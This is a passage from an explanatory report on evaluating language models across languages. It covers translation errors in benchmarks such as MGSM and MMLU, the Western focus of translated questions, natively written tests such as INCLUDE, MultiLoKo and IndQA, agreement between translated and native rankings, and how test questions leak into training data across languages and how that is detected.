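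Translation errors are easy to miss when models can guess the intended meaning. One German translation has "Thursday" where the English has "Tuesday", which makes the problem unsolvable as written. Most models worked out what was meant and answered correctly, so the team found the mistake only by reading the question. Mistranslations that make a problem easier would be even harder to catch.

Using Gemini to write and check the new translations might also favour Gemini. Peter and colleagues thought this effect was negligible because all the strong models solved nearly every question. But machine-translated wording might be easier for language models in general, and the high scores of Gemini's competitors do not rule that out.

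Even so, a question that asks about the girls who are in the scouts instead of those who are not is wrong regardless of how the error was found. Correcting the questions raised the German scores of all eleven models, from four developers, by similar amounts (4.8 to 6.8 points), as one would expect if a dozen or more of the German questions had been faulty.

*Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) studied five English tests that the translation service DeepL had translated into 20 European languages, without singling out the questions that models fail. Language models marked translation errors by comparing each translation with the English. Accuracy was about 6 to 8 points lower on questions with a translation error, after controlling for whether the tested model had solved the English version and for oddities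 in the English text. The estimate is rough, because even the best annotator, GPT-5.2, agreed only moderately with professional translators about where the errors were. Removing the estimated effect of the errors changed the models' scores but mostly did not change their ranking.

Native speakers, rather than a model, can make the final corrections. Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 school mathematics problems into templates in 15 languages and generated 20 versions of each. They reviewed every template on which Claude Opus 4.8 gave a wrong answer, and native speakers corrected the faulty translations. One question, about how much more likely one roll of a die was than another outcome, did not specify whether the answer should be a ratio or a difference in percentage points. Native speakers had already reviewed the translations with a model's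 help, so the search for errors did not rely entirely on Claude's wrong answers. Thellmann, Stadler and Färber (2026), in *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks*, likewise concluded that automated checks can help decide what to review first but cannot replace human judgment.

### Where a gap remains

With both repairs, the gap almost disappears for the strongest models in the study but not for the smaller ones. The average gaps below cover all ten languages other than English.

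| Model | Average gap, original | Average gap, corrected | English, corrected | Lowest other score, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.4 points | 0.1 points | 99.6% | 98.8% (Bengali, French) |
| GPT-5 | 5.4 points | 0.4 points | 99.6% | 98.4% (French, Swahili) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.5 points | 0.5 points | 99.6% | 98.0% (Thai) |
| GPT-5 Nano | 8.5 points | 2.5 points | 97.6% | 90.0% (Telugu) |
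| GPT OSS 20B | 9.6 points | 3.8 points | 99.6% | 81.2% (Swahili) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 14.0 points | 5.1 points | 100.0% | 91.2% (Bengali) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10.6 points | 6.8 points | 97.2% | 85.2% (Swahili) |

GPT OSS 20B, a small OpenAI model with downloadable weights, got 47 Swahili questions wrong but only one English question. GPT-5 answered 98.4% of the same Swahili questions correctly, so faulty questions can explain at most a few of the smaller model's errors. The smaller model's average gap of 3.8 points hides its weakness in Swahili, because it scored at least 94.8% in each of the other nine languages.

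Bajpai and colleagues tested models on the corrected questions with their own prompt and judges. GPT OSS 20B averaged 95.2% across the ten languages, close to the 95.8% that Peter and colleagues found, but Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 54.0%, compared with 98.5% in the earlier study. The prompts probably account for much of this difference, since Peter and colleagues asked for reasoning steps and Bajpai and colleagues did not. Haiku also scored only about 53% in English with Bajpai and colleagues' prompt, so its poor result had little to do with language.

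Enevoldsen and colleagues also found real gaps between languages when they tested open-weight models on their reviewed questions. By their estimate, a model with 32 billion parameters does about as well in Marathi as one with 10 billion does in English. Some of the difference comes from formatting. Models put the final answer in the requested box in 94.5% of German replies but 77.1% of Marathi ones, and Enevoldsen and colleagues counted replies without a readable answer as wrong. They regard following the instruction as part of the task. That is reasonable when a program has to read the answer, but less so when the goal is to measure mathematical skill. But models also got fewer of the intermediate calculations right in languages with less text on the web.

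On the original MGSM, the three strongest models in Peter and colleagues' study averaged between 92% and 93% outside English. The missing points were mostly due to faults in the questions and scoring, rather than the limits of the models. On the corrected version, all three average above 99%, which leaves too little room to measure any remaining differences between languages. The corrected scores therefore show that these models can do school arithmetic about equally well in eleven languages. They don't show how well the models do arithmetic in Wolof or understand law in Bengali, and Peter and colleagues expect that harder tests might still reveal large gaps.

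## What translated questions leave out

A flawless translation still contains only the questions an English-speaking author chose to ask. That hardly matters for school arithmetic, but it matters for MMLU, where even the instructions for a set of moral scenarios refer to "moral standards in the US". MMLU has almost nothing on Bangladeshi law or Bengali holidays, and a faithful translator cannot add questions about them.

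### How much of MMLU is about the West

For *Global MMLU*, 200 annotators read 2,850 of MMLU's English questions, 50 from each of its 57 subjects. They marked whether answering correctly required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. At least three people read each question, and it counted as culturally sensitive if at least half of them marked it as requiring the same one of these. By this rule, 792 questions (28%) were culturally sensitive and the rest were culturally agnostic.

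Western culture received 86.5% of the culture tags, and nearly three quarters of the questions about it required knowledge of the United States. African culture received 1.1%, which is fewer than ten questions in the whole sample. North America received 64.5% of the region tags and Europe received 20.4%. The annotators marked 68% of the humanities questions as sensitive, but only about 3% of those in science, technology and mathematics.

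Across the full set, the two large open models averaged 66.8% on the sensitive questions and 61.6% on the agnostic ones, probably because models tend to do better in the humanities than in science and medicine. On a smaller version with 200 questions of each kind, models did worse on the sensitive ones, so it is unclear whether American content raises or lowers a model's score in translation. Either way, the score is almost no evidence of what the model knows about life in Africa or Latin America.

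*Global MMLU* also reports that model rankings are less stable on culturally sensitive questions. When 14 models were ranked on only these questions, an average of 5.7 ranks per language changed from the full-sample ranking, compared with 3.4 on only the culturally agnostic questions. Some of this difference comes from the method. The agnostic questions make up 72% of the sample, so they largely determine the full-sample ranking. The sensitive set is also smaller, which makes its scores noisier, and it contains so little science that a model weak in science would move up regardless of its cultural knowledge.

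In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann and colleagues used equal numbers of culturally sensitive and other MMLU questions. The two sets ranked 29 models very similarly, with correlations of .91 to .94. Some of the models were very weak, which makes a ranking more stable. Even so, models may not rank very differently on MMLU's culturally sensitive questions than on the rest. The comparison doesn't show how they would rank on questions outside MMLU.

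### Where local questions come from

Many benchmarks are written originally in the language they test, but developers mostly report scores on translated ones. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks*, reviewed 2,024 papers from 2021 to 2024 and found that 61.4% of the benchmarks involved no translation.

Local exams are one source of native questions. For *INCLUDE*, Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) collected 197,243 questions from 1,926 exams in 52 countries, including university entrance exams, medical and legal licensing exams and driving tests. They classed about two thirds of the questions as specific to a region: 19% of all questions concern local laws and procedures, 16% concern culture or history, and 30% are in a catch-all group, such as questions on business practice, whose answers may depend on the region. These shares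 are approximate because the team labelled whole exams rather than single questions.

Exams leave out most of daily life, which *Global PIQA* (2025) covers with questions on topics such as food, clothing and household objects. More than 350 researchers contributed to the questions. One group read its questions aloud to parents and grandparents to check that they sounded natural. A few groups had a language model write first drafts, and the two that reported how many they kept discarded about 80% or more of the drafts.

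Hupkes and Bogoychev based the questions in *MultiLoKo* on passages sampled from the most visited Wikipedia pages in each language. Annotators rated how local each topic was, and the team dropped globally known topics such as YouTube. Native speakers then wrote difficult questions, each with one short correct answer, and a question was accepted only if two other people arrived at the same answer.

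OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes a test that 261 experts wrote about Indian law, food, literature and other subjects. Its 12 languages include English and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. For each question, the experts listed what a good answer should contain or avoid and weighted each point. A language model checks which points a reply satisfies.

| Test | Languages | Questions per language | Type of answer | Score from guessing | Best early score |
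|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INCLUDE (main subset) | 44 | Up to 550 | Choice of four | 25% | 79.0% (GPT-4o, 2024) |
| Global PIQA (native part) | 136 varieties | 100 | Choice of two | 50% | 93.4% (late 2025) |
| MultiLoKo | 31 | 500 | Short answer | Near zero | 34.4% (Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2025) |
| IndQA | 12 | About 190 on average | Free answer | Near zero | 34.9% (GPT-5, 2025) |

The best scores range from 34% to 93%, so a test written by local people is not necessarily hard. The models date from different years, but the type of answer required probably affects the scores too. A model that has only partly learned a local fact can often pick it from a list even if it could not have produced it.

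*Global PIQA* shows that having few answer options can hide large gaps between languages. Besides its native questions, it has 103 questions about everyday objects and events, written in English to be as free of local culture as possible and then translated into 131 language varieties. Each has four options. On these questions, even the best closed model scored 68 points lower in its worst language than in its best. Its lowest score was therefore at most 32%, while guessing would get about 25%. With two options, guessing would get about 50%, so a gap that large could appear only if the model did worse than chance. The translated questions revealed a larger failure than the native ones because they had more options and were the same in every language.

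The instructions with a question also affect the result. Aya Expanse 32B, a multilingual model from Cohere, scored 52.4% on INCLUDE with instructions in the language of the question, and 60.0% with English instructions that included a request to consider the region. The same change made little difference to GPT-4o's score.

### Questions chosen because models failed them

OpenAI built IndQA partly because it considered MMMLU saturated. To leave room for improvement, it tried the experts' questions on GPT-4o, o3, GPT-4.5 and, for some questions, GPT-5. It kept only the questions that most of these models failed to answer acceptably.

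At launch, Adda247, an Indian exam-preparation site, listed GPT-5 at 34.9%, Gemini 2.5 Pro at 34.3%, Gemini 2.5 Flash at 29.7%, Grok 4 at 28.5%, o3 at 28.1%, GPT-4o at 20.3% and GPT-4 Turbo at 12.1%. Most of the questions GPT-5 would have found easy were removed before the test began, so its score does not mean that it can handle only a third of what people might ask about Indian culture.

The filter also puts the models used to select questions at a disadvantage. Suppose two equally good models each answer 600 of 1,000 candidate questions acceptably, 450 of them in common. If a developer keeps only the 400 questions that the first model failed, that model scores zero, apart from any it gets right on a second attempt. The second model still answers 150 of the 400, or 37.5%. IndQA's filter is milder because it kept questions that a majority of several models failed, but OpenAI acknowledges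 that it could still disadvantage its own models relative to other companies' models. The filter could account for all of Gemini 2.5 Flash's 1.6-point lead over o3.

The scores still reflect real differences in ability. GPT-5 came first even though it had been used to reject some of the questions, and GPT-4 Turbo, which was not part of the filter, came last. GPT-5's lead of 0.6 points over Gemini 2.5 Pro is too small to show which is better, and it might have been larger without the filter.

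OpenAI intends to use IndQA mainly to track progress within a family of models, which avoids comparisons with other companies' models. But a newer model that wasn't used in the filter has an advantage over older ones that were, so it would score higher even if it were no better. This may explain part of the rise from o3 to GPT-5, because OpenAI used GPT-5 to filter only some of the questions. OpenAI also warns against comparing scores between languages, because each language has different questions.

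GPT-5's scores vary widely across other tests. On the Multilingual Index in Artificial Analysis' *Hindi Language*, it scores 91 in Hindi, and the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 94. On *IndicParam* (2025), a test in low-resource Indian languages, GPT-5 had the best result of any model with 45%. The gap between its 91 in Hindi and its 34.9 on IndQA does not measure how much a lack of cultural knowledge lowers its score, because IndQA also covers other languages, requires free-form answers and excludes most questions that earlier models could answer. But a reader who saw only the Hindi score would not know that so many questions about India remained difficult.

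### Agreement with people's votes

If native questions are better, models that do well on them might also be the ones speakers of the language prefer. Wu and colleagues checked this with Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. They ranked 30 models by votes up to the end of 2024 and by scores on several tests. The table gives the rank correlations.

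| Test | Origin | Chinese | French, German, Spanish and Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM (school mathematics) | Human translation | .86 | .71 to .85 |
| ARC (school science) | Machine translation | .82 | .74 to .80 |
| CMMLU (Chinese exams) | Native | .68 | none |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | Machine translation | .55 | .61 to .77 |
| Global MMLU | Translation checked or made by people | .49 | .33 to .42 |
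| MMLU | Machine translation | .47 | .30 to .40 |
| XNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | Human translation | .23 | .24 to .59 |
| XQuAD (finding an answer in a paragraph) | Human translation | .11 | .15 to .30 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that localised tests match human judgment much better than translated ones, citing correlations of .68 for CMMLU and .47 and .49 for two translated versions of MMLU. That comparison uses only one native test in one language. With only 30 models, the true value behind a correlation of .49 could plausibly be anywhere from about .15 to .72, so even the difference between these exams is uncertain. Two other translated tests, MGSM and ARC, match human judgment better than CMMLU does. A test's subject matter therefore seems to matter at least as much as where its questions come from.

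The votes are also a questionable standard for judging tests of local knowledge. In each of the six languages Wu and colleagues sampled, between 30% and 45% of requests were for help with writing. People voting on such replies may reward a clear style or a helpful tone and miss a wrong date. A test could therefore measure knowledge of Chinese history very well but predict poorly which model people prefer.

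### Seven native tests and their translated substitutes

Comparing a translated test directly with native ones avoids the problem of votes. In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann and colleagues studied proxy validity, or how far a translated test leads to the same conclusions as a native one. They gave 29 open-weight models native tests in Swedish, Danish, Norwegian, Estonian and Lithuanian, and compared the results with those from DeepL translations of MMLU into the same languages. The native tests came from six sources but gave seven pairings, because INCLUDE supplied both an Estonian and a Lithuanian set.

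They measured rank agreement with Kendall's tau. Leaving ties aside, it is

τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

With 29 models there are 406 pairs. A τ of .89 means that the two tests disagree about 22 of them, while a τ of .51 means that they disagree about 99. (Kendall's τ usually comes out lower than the kind of correlation that Wu and colleagues used, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.)

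| Native test | Culturally sensitive questions | τ with translated MMLU | Top five in common | Top three in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish entrance and licensing exams | 14% | .89 | 5 | 1 |
| Estonian school exams | 45% | .88 | 5 | 2 |
| INCLUDE, Lithuanian | 69% | .87 | 5 | 1 |
| Norwegian broadcaster's quiz | 86% | .85 | 4 | 1 |
| Danish citizenship and residence tests | 95% | .82 | 3 | 1 |
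| INCLUDE, Estonian | 17% | .72 | 3 | 2 |
| Swedish facts | 98% | .51 | 3 | 1 |

GPT-5.2 labelled the questions as culturally sensitive or not, and matched the majority of three human annotators on 90.6% of a sample. The share of sensitive questions does not by itself determine how closely a benchmark's ranking of models agrees with that of translated MMLU. The Norwegian quiz is mostly local yet ranks models much as translated MMLU does, while the Estonian part of INCLUDE is mostly general and agrees less. The Estonian set has only 224 questions, so chance may have lowered its agreement. Agreement was highest for the Swedish exams, which are largely licensing exams for physicians, dentists, audiologists and pharmacists and so overlap with MMLU's medical questions.

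A high τ is easier to reach than it looks because the models varied so much in size, from 0.4 to 123 billion parameters. Thellmann and colleagues divided them by size into groups of seven, eight, seven and seven. If two tests ranked these groups in the same order but ranked the models within each group at random, their τ would still average .78. Agreement was much weaker at the top. The Swedish exams and translated MMLU had the same top five models but only one in common in their top three, so a developer choosing among the best few could easily pick a different model depending on the test.

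### What the translated score adds

Strong models tend to do well on every test, so two tests can agree without measuring the same knowledge. Thellmann and colleagues therefore asked whether translated MMLU predicts native scores better than general information about the models does. For each pairing, they fitted two regressions, which are formulas for predicting the native score:

1. native score = *a* + *b* × log(model size) + *c* × Belebele score
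2. native score = *a* + *b* × log(model size) + *c* × Belebele score + *d* × translated MMLU score

Belebele, the parallel reading test, stands in for how well a model understands the language. The second regression includes more information than the first, so it can't fit the data worse, and what matters is how much better it fits. *R*² measures fit as the share of the variation in models' native scores that a regression accounts for.

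| Native test | *R*² without translated MMLU | *R*² with it | Share of the remainder explained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish entrance and licensing exams | .856 | .984 | 89% | Robust |
| INCLUDE, Lithuanian | .890 | .965 | 69% | Robust |
| Norwegian broadcaster's quiz | .934 | .975 | 62% | Robust |
| Estonian school exams | .954 | .979 | 53% | Robust |
| INCLUDE, Estonian | .818 | .877 | 32% | Marginal |
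| Danish citizenship and residence tests | .951 | .960 | 18% | Marginal |
| Swedish facts | .353 | .388 | 5% | Null |

The fourth column can be calculated from the published correlations. For the Swedish exams, size and Belebele leave 14.4% of the variation unexplained, and translated MMLU explains 89% of that remainder.

A pairing counted as robust if it passed three checks. The improvement had to be statistically significant, the 95% interval for *d* from repeatedly resampling the models had to exclude zero, and *d* had to stay positive and significant whichever of the 17 model families was left out. Marginal pairings showed a significant improvement but failed another check. For example, the Danish result lost significance when the Cohere, Llama or Qwen family was left out. The improvement for Swedish facts was not significant.

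MMLU adds little to predictions of the Danish results because model size and Belebele already account for 95% of the variation. Belebele is also translated, so translated tests can still be useful for predicting these results. Model size and two translated tests together account for at least 88% of the variation on six of the seven native tests. On the seventh, which covers Swedish facts, they account for less than half.

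Thellmann and colleagues added each model's English MMLU score to both regressions to check whether translated MMLU helps merely because some models do well on MMLU's subject matter in any language. The translated score still improved the prediction significantly for the same six pairings. The evidence for Swedish facts was mixed, because the improvement was not significant but the interval for *d* excluded zero.

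The most natural explanation for the weak result on Swedish facts is that an American exam cannot measure what a model knows about Swedish personalities and events. But the Swedish facts test was also the only native test on which models had to write their own answers. Some models may be good at choosing from a list but poor at recalling a name, or may phrase a correct answer in a way the scoring does not accept. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need a multiple-choice test of Swedish facts or an open-ended test of general knowledge in Swedish.

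MultiLoKo's local and translated questions both require short written answers, and its 11 models ranked the same on both. Local content can therefore leave a ranking unchanged when the format stays the same, which makes it more plausible that format contributed to the Swedish result. However, MultiLoKo ranks models by their average over many languages, so a model's unusual strengths or weaknesses in single languages may cancel out.

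The Nordic and Baltic results may not carry over to languages with much less text or worse machine translation. The 29 models also included none of the leading closed models, which are closer in ability than models with 0.4 billion and 123 billion parameters. Small differences in test content could therefore change the ranking of the leading models more often.

### Ranking models and measuring how good they are

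Rank correlations and regressions cannot show whether translated scores are too high. If every model scored exactly 20 points more on a translated test than on a native one, both tests would rank the models identically, and a regression would predict every native score exactly. *Gold vs. Translation* therefore provides evidence about which models are better, but not about how well any of them perform.

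*MultiLoKo* has evidence on both questions. Besides writing local questions for each language, Hupkes and Bogoychev had people translate the English set into the other 30 languages. Averaged over those languages, the translated and local scores differed by less than one point for eight of the 11 models. In single languages, the differences were large. GPT-4o scored 22 points higher on translated questions than on local ones in one language and 14 points lower in another. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the extremes were 21 points higher and 15 points lower. (The paper defines the direction of this difference inconsistently, and the one given here is the one that fits its model rankings.)

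With 250 questions of each kind per language and scores around 34%, chance alone would produce a gap of roughly 9 points between the two kinds in the most extreme of 30 languages. The largest observed gaps are well beyond that. The kind of question also affects which languages look weak. Rankings of the languages by difficulty on the two kinds correlated at only .54 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and .64 for GPT-4o.

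Translated tests are a reasonable way to compare models of clearly different strength, because they are cheap and contain the same questions in every language. A company that only needs to pick the stronger of two such models can often rely on them. But a city deciding whether a chatbot is accurate enough to explain local housing rules needs to know the model's error rate on those rules, and a score on questions about American law is poor evidence of that.

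Native tests also make it hard to measure a model's level in a language, because the questions differ between languages. Tagalog had the second-highest average score on MultiLoKo's local questions, ahead of languages with far more digital text. Hupkes and Bogoychev suspect that the Tagalog writers asked easier questions. To see how much of a low score was due to the difficulty of the questions, they also had the local questions translated into English. The Bengali set went from 26th easiest to 4th, which suggests that its questions were not unusually hard and that the models' Bengali was the larger problem.

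For most languages, though, models did better on local questions in the local language than in English. Averaged over the 30 languages, the advantage was 3.1 points for GPT-4o and 6.4 points for Llama 3.1 405B, even though models are generally stronger in English. The models had probably learned many of these facts from text in the local language and could not always use them in English. A test made only of translated English questions would miss this advantage, because it is based on the assumption that everything a model knows comes from English.

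## Test questions that reach the training data through another language

Contamination can raise a model's score on a translated question even if only the English original was in its training data. MGSM's problems were online in English for about a year before anyone translated them. The source text of a translation benchmark can also be in the training data. Goyal, Gao and colleagues built the benchmark in *The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation* (2021) by taking 3,001 English sentences from public Wikimedia sites and having them translated into 101 languages, so a model trained on those sites may have been trained on the English source of every translation in the test.

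Developers usually check for contamination by searching the training data for strings from the test questions. For GPT-4, OpenAI took three random 50-character strings from each exam question and counted the question as contaminated if any of them appeared in the training data (*GPT-4 Technical Report*, 2023). This method would almost never detect a Spanish translation of an English question. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), which describes a training corpus machine-translated into 36 languages, acknowledges that translated questions can pass through its filter, which searches for runs of 8 to 13 words from the test sets.

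### Training on translated test questions

In *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) deliberately created such leaks to see how much they could matter. They translated three English multiple-choice tests into seven languages and trained two models on the translations, one test and one language at a time, then gave the models the original English tests.

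| Model | English test | Before | After training on the English test | After training on a translation (lowest to highest of seven languages) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | MMLU | 63.8% | 98.0% | 65.3% to 80.6% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | ARC-Challenge | 60.8% | 91.6% | 46.2% to 79.9% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | MathQA | 42.0% | 97.8% | 81.7% to 95.1% |
| Qwen1.5 7B | MMLU | 60.1% | 97.9% | 62.0% to 77.5% |
| Qwen1.5 7B | ARC-Challenge | 64.2% | 97.0% | 52.6% to 84.0% |
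| Qwen1.5 7B | MathQA | 39.0% | 95.6% | 77.0% to 90.4% |

MMLU scores rose in all 14 cases, by 1.4 to 17.4 points, and generally more after training on European languages than on Asian ones. The gains were largest on MathQA, where most answers are numbers and look the same in every language. On ARC-Challenge, half of the models scored lower than before, which Yao and colleagues attribute to poor translations. The models were trained on the translated tests 36 times, probably far more often than would happen through an accidental leak. The experiment shows that answers memorised in one language can raise scores in another, but it doesn't measure how much this adds to the scores of ordinary models.

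Uppadhyay and colleagues later reversed the direction of this experiment, describing it as English contamination that raised scores on translated tests. That direction matters more for multilingual benchmarks, because English test sets are much easier to find online than their translations, but the experiment provides less evidence about it. When Yao and colleagues tested LLaMA on MMLU in several languages, training on the English questions gave the second-lowest average of any training language, 52.0%, and training on French gave the highest.

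Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, repeated the test with Arabic and four small models. Adding Arabic translations of the MMLU test questions to the fine-tuning data raised English scores by 2.8 to 11.3 points. Some of this gain may come from extra practice with multiple-choice questions. Gemma 3 1B's score, for example, rose from 22.0%, below the 25% expected from guessing, to 28.4%. Training on other Arabic multiple-choice questions would have shown how much of the gain came from practice. Results were mixed on XQuAD, where the model receives a paragraph containing the answer.

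### Looking for memory in the model's behaviour

Outsiders can rarely search the training data, so they look for signs of memorisation in how a model behaves. Yao and colleagues tried three methods of doing this. One tests whether a model can reproduce the answer options word for word. LLaMA's accuracy on this test rose from 10% to 73% after it was trained on the English MMLU. When it was trained on translations instead, its accuracy was between 2% and 5%, so by this measure the contaminated models appeared to have memorised less of the benchmark than the original model.

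The "choice confusion" test replaces a question's wrong options with correct answers to other questions. This makes the question easier for a model that understands it, since an answer about the French Revolution is plainly wrong for a question about enzymes. But a model that has memorised the answers may recognise all the options as correct. The original LLaMA rose from 63.8% to 90.1% on the altered MMLU, while the version trained on a Spanish translation of the test fell from 80.6% to 62.8%. In 41 of the 42 cases of translated contamination, the model gained less from the change than its uncontaminated version did.

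The method may partly be detecting damage from so much repeated training. LLaMA trained on the Korean ARC-Challenge scored only 46.2% on the original English test, so it had no inflated score to detect, and it scored close to chance on the altered test. The method is also harder to use on released models, which have no clean version for comparison. Yao and colleagues named Phi-2 as possibly contaminated on MMLU because it gained only 1.2 points from the easier options. But Phi-2 had scored 23.8% on the original, no better than guessing, so contamination had evidently not helped it.

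### Memorised translations

Translation tests can leak between language pairs. In *When Flores Bloomz Wrong*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Bloomz, a model whose documentation lists FLORES among its training data. They scored its translations with BLEU, which measures how much a translation's wording overlaps with a reference translation, on a scale from 0 to 100. Bloomz scored 40 to 90 when translating FLORES sentences into eight of the 15 languages tested, including Tamil, Malayalam and Odia. On two other datasets, its translations from English into those three languages scored close to zero.

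Bloomz had memorised the translations themselves, and inputs in many languages could trigger them. It scored above 10 BLEU on some translations from Ewe and Maori, which were not among its training languages. Tan and colleagues also fine-tuned a Llama model on FLORES pairs that always had English on one side. Its BLEU scores on most other pairs rose too, by up to 16 points, but its scores on a measure of whether the translations had the right meaning mostly fell. Memorising the text in a few languages can therefore raise a model's average over hundreds of language pairs.

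### The order test

*Contamination Report for Multilingual Benchmarks* (Ahuja, Gumma and Sitaram, 2024) checked seven models on seven benchmarks and found evidence of contamination in 45 of the 49 combinations, including all seven models on FLORES. It used a test from *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023). The test compares the probability a model gives to a dataset's items in their published order with the probability it gives them after shuffling, because a model trained on the file may memorise the published order.

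This comparison is valid only if the order of the questions is arbitrary. When Oren and colleagues ran the test on MMLU, they had to exclude 14 of its 57 subjects because the test flagged GPT-2 or a model trained only on medical papers, neither of which could have seen MMLU. Ahuja and colleagues had no such control models, and their report does not estimate how much of a benchmark a model has seen.

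The order test also misses translated contamination. In Yao and colleagues' experiment, it flagged one of 42 such cases, fewer than the about two expected by chance at a 5% threshold.

### Two newer tests in the 2026 audit

For their audit of multilingual benchmarks, Uppadhyay and colleagues ran two other tests on seven openly available models. Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025), in *STAMP Your Content*, designed the first for people who are about to publish a dataset. The publisher has a language model write several paraphrases of each item, each with a different watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words. The publisher releases one version and keeps the others private. A model that has not trained on the public version should find all of them about equally predictable. The test uses perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts a text, and calculates for each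 item

*d* = perplexity of the public version − average perplexity of the private versions

It then checks whether the average of *d* over *n* items is clearly below zero, using

*t* = mean of *d* / (standard deviation of *d* / √*n*)

The audit applied STAMP to benchmarks that were already public, so it compared the original items with nine paraphrases by a Qwen model. It flagged a model-language pair if the chance of such a result without contamination was below 5%.

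*Data Contamination Quiz* (Golchin and Surdeanu, 2023) provides the second test. The model is given an original test item, three copies with some words replaced by synonyms, and the option "none of these", and has to pick the original. In one item, a hotel chain "has announced" that it is investing in new hotels, while in an altered copy it "has revealed" that it is allocating money to them. Only memory of the wording should help the model choose. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time, but models also favour certain positions in a list, so a preliminary quiz with only altered copies identifies the positions that a model tends to avoid, and the real quiz puts the original there.

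| Benchmark | Model-language pairs flagged by STAMP | Share flagged | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS-X | 19 of 28 | 67.9% | 32.6% |
| MGSM | 35 of 77 | 45.5% | 30.9% |
| AfriMGSM (MGSM problems in African languages) | 26 of 124 | 21.0% | 18.4% |
| IndicParam | 3 of 69 | 4.3% | 14.7% |
| MMMLU | 2 of 98 | 2.0% | 19.6% |
| Global MMLU | 5 of 292 | 1.7% | 17.5% |
| FLORES | 15 of 1,252 | 1.2% | none |
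| INCLUDE | 3 of 308 | 1.0% | 18.8% |
| MILU | 0 of 77 | 0.0% | 21.7% |

PAWS-X and MGSM stand out on both tests, which is fairly good evidence that several of these models trained on them. The low rates are harder to interpret because STAMP, as used here, seems to flag too few pairs. With a 5% threshold, a well-calibrated test would flag about 5% of clean pairs by chance, or some 15 on INCLUDE and 63 on FLORES, but the audit found 3 and 15 respectively.

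Rastogi and colleagues had warned about comparing original text with paraphrases. Text written by a language model tends to be more predictable to other language models than text written by people, so the paraphrases can have lower perplexity even if the tested model trained on the originals, which would hide contamination. Clumsy paraphrases would bias the comparison the other way and produce false flags. They avoided the problem by having the same model write both the public and private versions, and they state that their method can't be used on content that is already public.

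Uppadhyay and colleagues conclude that older and better-known datasets are more contaminated. Age matters, because Llama 3.1 came out in July 2024, before Global MMLU, INCLUDE and MILU existed. But Global MMLU's questions are translations of an exam that has been online in English since 2020. Both contamination tests check whether a model has memorised exact wording in the language being tested, so a model could have memorised the English answers and still appear uncontaminated in Bengali.

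### The disagreement on FLORES

The order test flagged all seven models on FLORES, while STAMP flagged 1.2% of model-language pairs. A likely explanation is that the order of FLORES sentences has meaning. Goyal and colleagues usually took three to five consecutive sentences from each article, and any competent model will assign these a higher probability in their original order than shuffled, whether or not it was trained on FLORES. Uppadhyay and colleagues suggest instead that the older methods measure overlap in wording and that STAMP measures memorisation. This seems less likely, because Ahuja and colleagues' order test didn't measure overlap in wording.

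The two sets of models also differ, but both include Llama 3.1 8B. The order test flagged it, while STAMP flagged it in only 3 of 204 languages. Tan and colleagues used its chat-tuned version as their uncontaminated comparison for Bloomz and found little sign of memorisation in its translations, so the order test was probably wrong about this model.

The other models may still be contaminated. *Cultivar* (2026) adapts FLORES sentences to other places while keeping their structure. Aya Expanse 8B scored over 8 BLEU points lower on the adapted sentences than on FLORES, while most other models' scores changed by less than 2 points. STAMP had flagged Aya Expanse 8B in only 2 of 204 languages, and *Cultivar* found no direct evidence that the model had memorised the exact text. The model may have overfitted to sentences like those in FLORES, or it may handle unfamiliar local details badly.

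### Why a low rate may mean a weak detector

In the quiz, models recognised English items more often than items in other languages. On AfriMGSM, they picked the original 45.7% of the time in English and 15.3% on average in the other languages. Less of the African-language text had probably leaked, which could explain the gap, but the quiz was also worse at detecting leaks in those languages. GPT-4.1 wrote the altered copies, and in Amharic its copies of AfriMGSM items differed from the originals by only 5.8%, compared with 48.1% for Global MMLU in English. In eight of the 85 combinations of benchmark and language, the options were so alike that even a model that had memorised the test would have struggled to choose.

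Errors in the copies can have the opposite effect, because a model can reject a misspelled option even if the original was not in its training data. STAMP has similar problems because it needs paraphrases that keep the meaning, and these are harder to produce in languages that the paraphrasing model handles less well. Uneven paraphrase quality adds noise to the comparison, which makes contamination harder to detect.

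Quiz scores also depend on which benchmark the instructions name. AfriMGSM and MGSM contain the same English problems, so Uppadhyay and colleagues gave the models the same 100 items under each name. The scores differed by 9.7 points on average, and by 23 points for Gemma 3 12B. Smaller differences between models or languages are therefore weak evidence of contamination.

Low rates may still be partly real. *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation* (2025) deliberately added translation test items to training data and found that contamination had a measurable effect only in languages with enough training text. The audit can't show how much of a low rate comes from this and how much from a weak detector.

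Finding no matches is also weak evidence of clean training data in better-resourced languages. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) reports that contamination has worsened sharply and now affects base models, before any chat training. It searched the outputs of four models for items from 20 benchmarks and warns that zero matches do not rule out contamination. Developers seldom publish contamination tests. Of the 23 model releases that Uppadhyay and colleagues checked, three reported such tests, and none of those covered leaks between languages.

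### From a flag to a number of points

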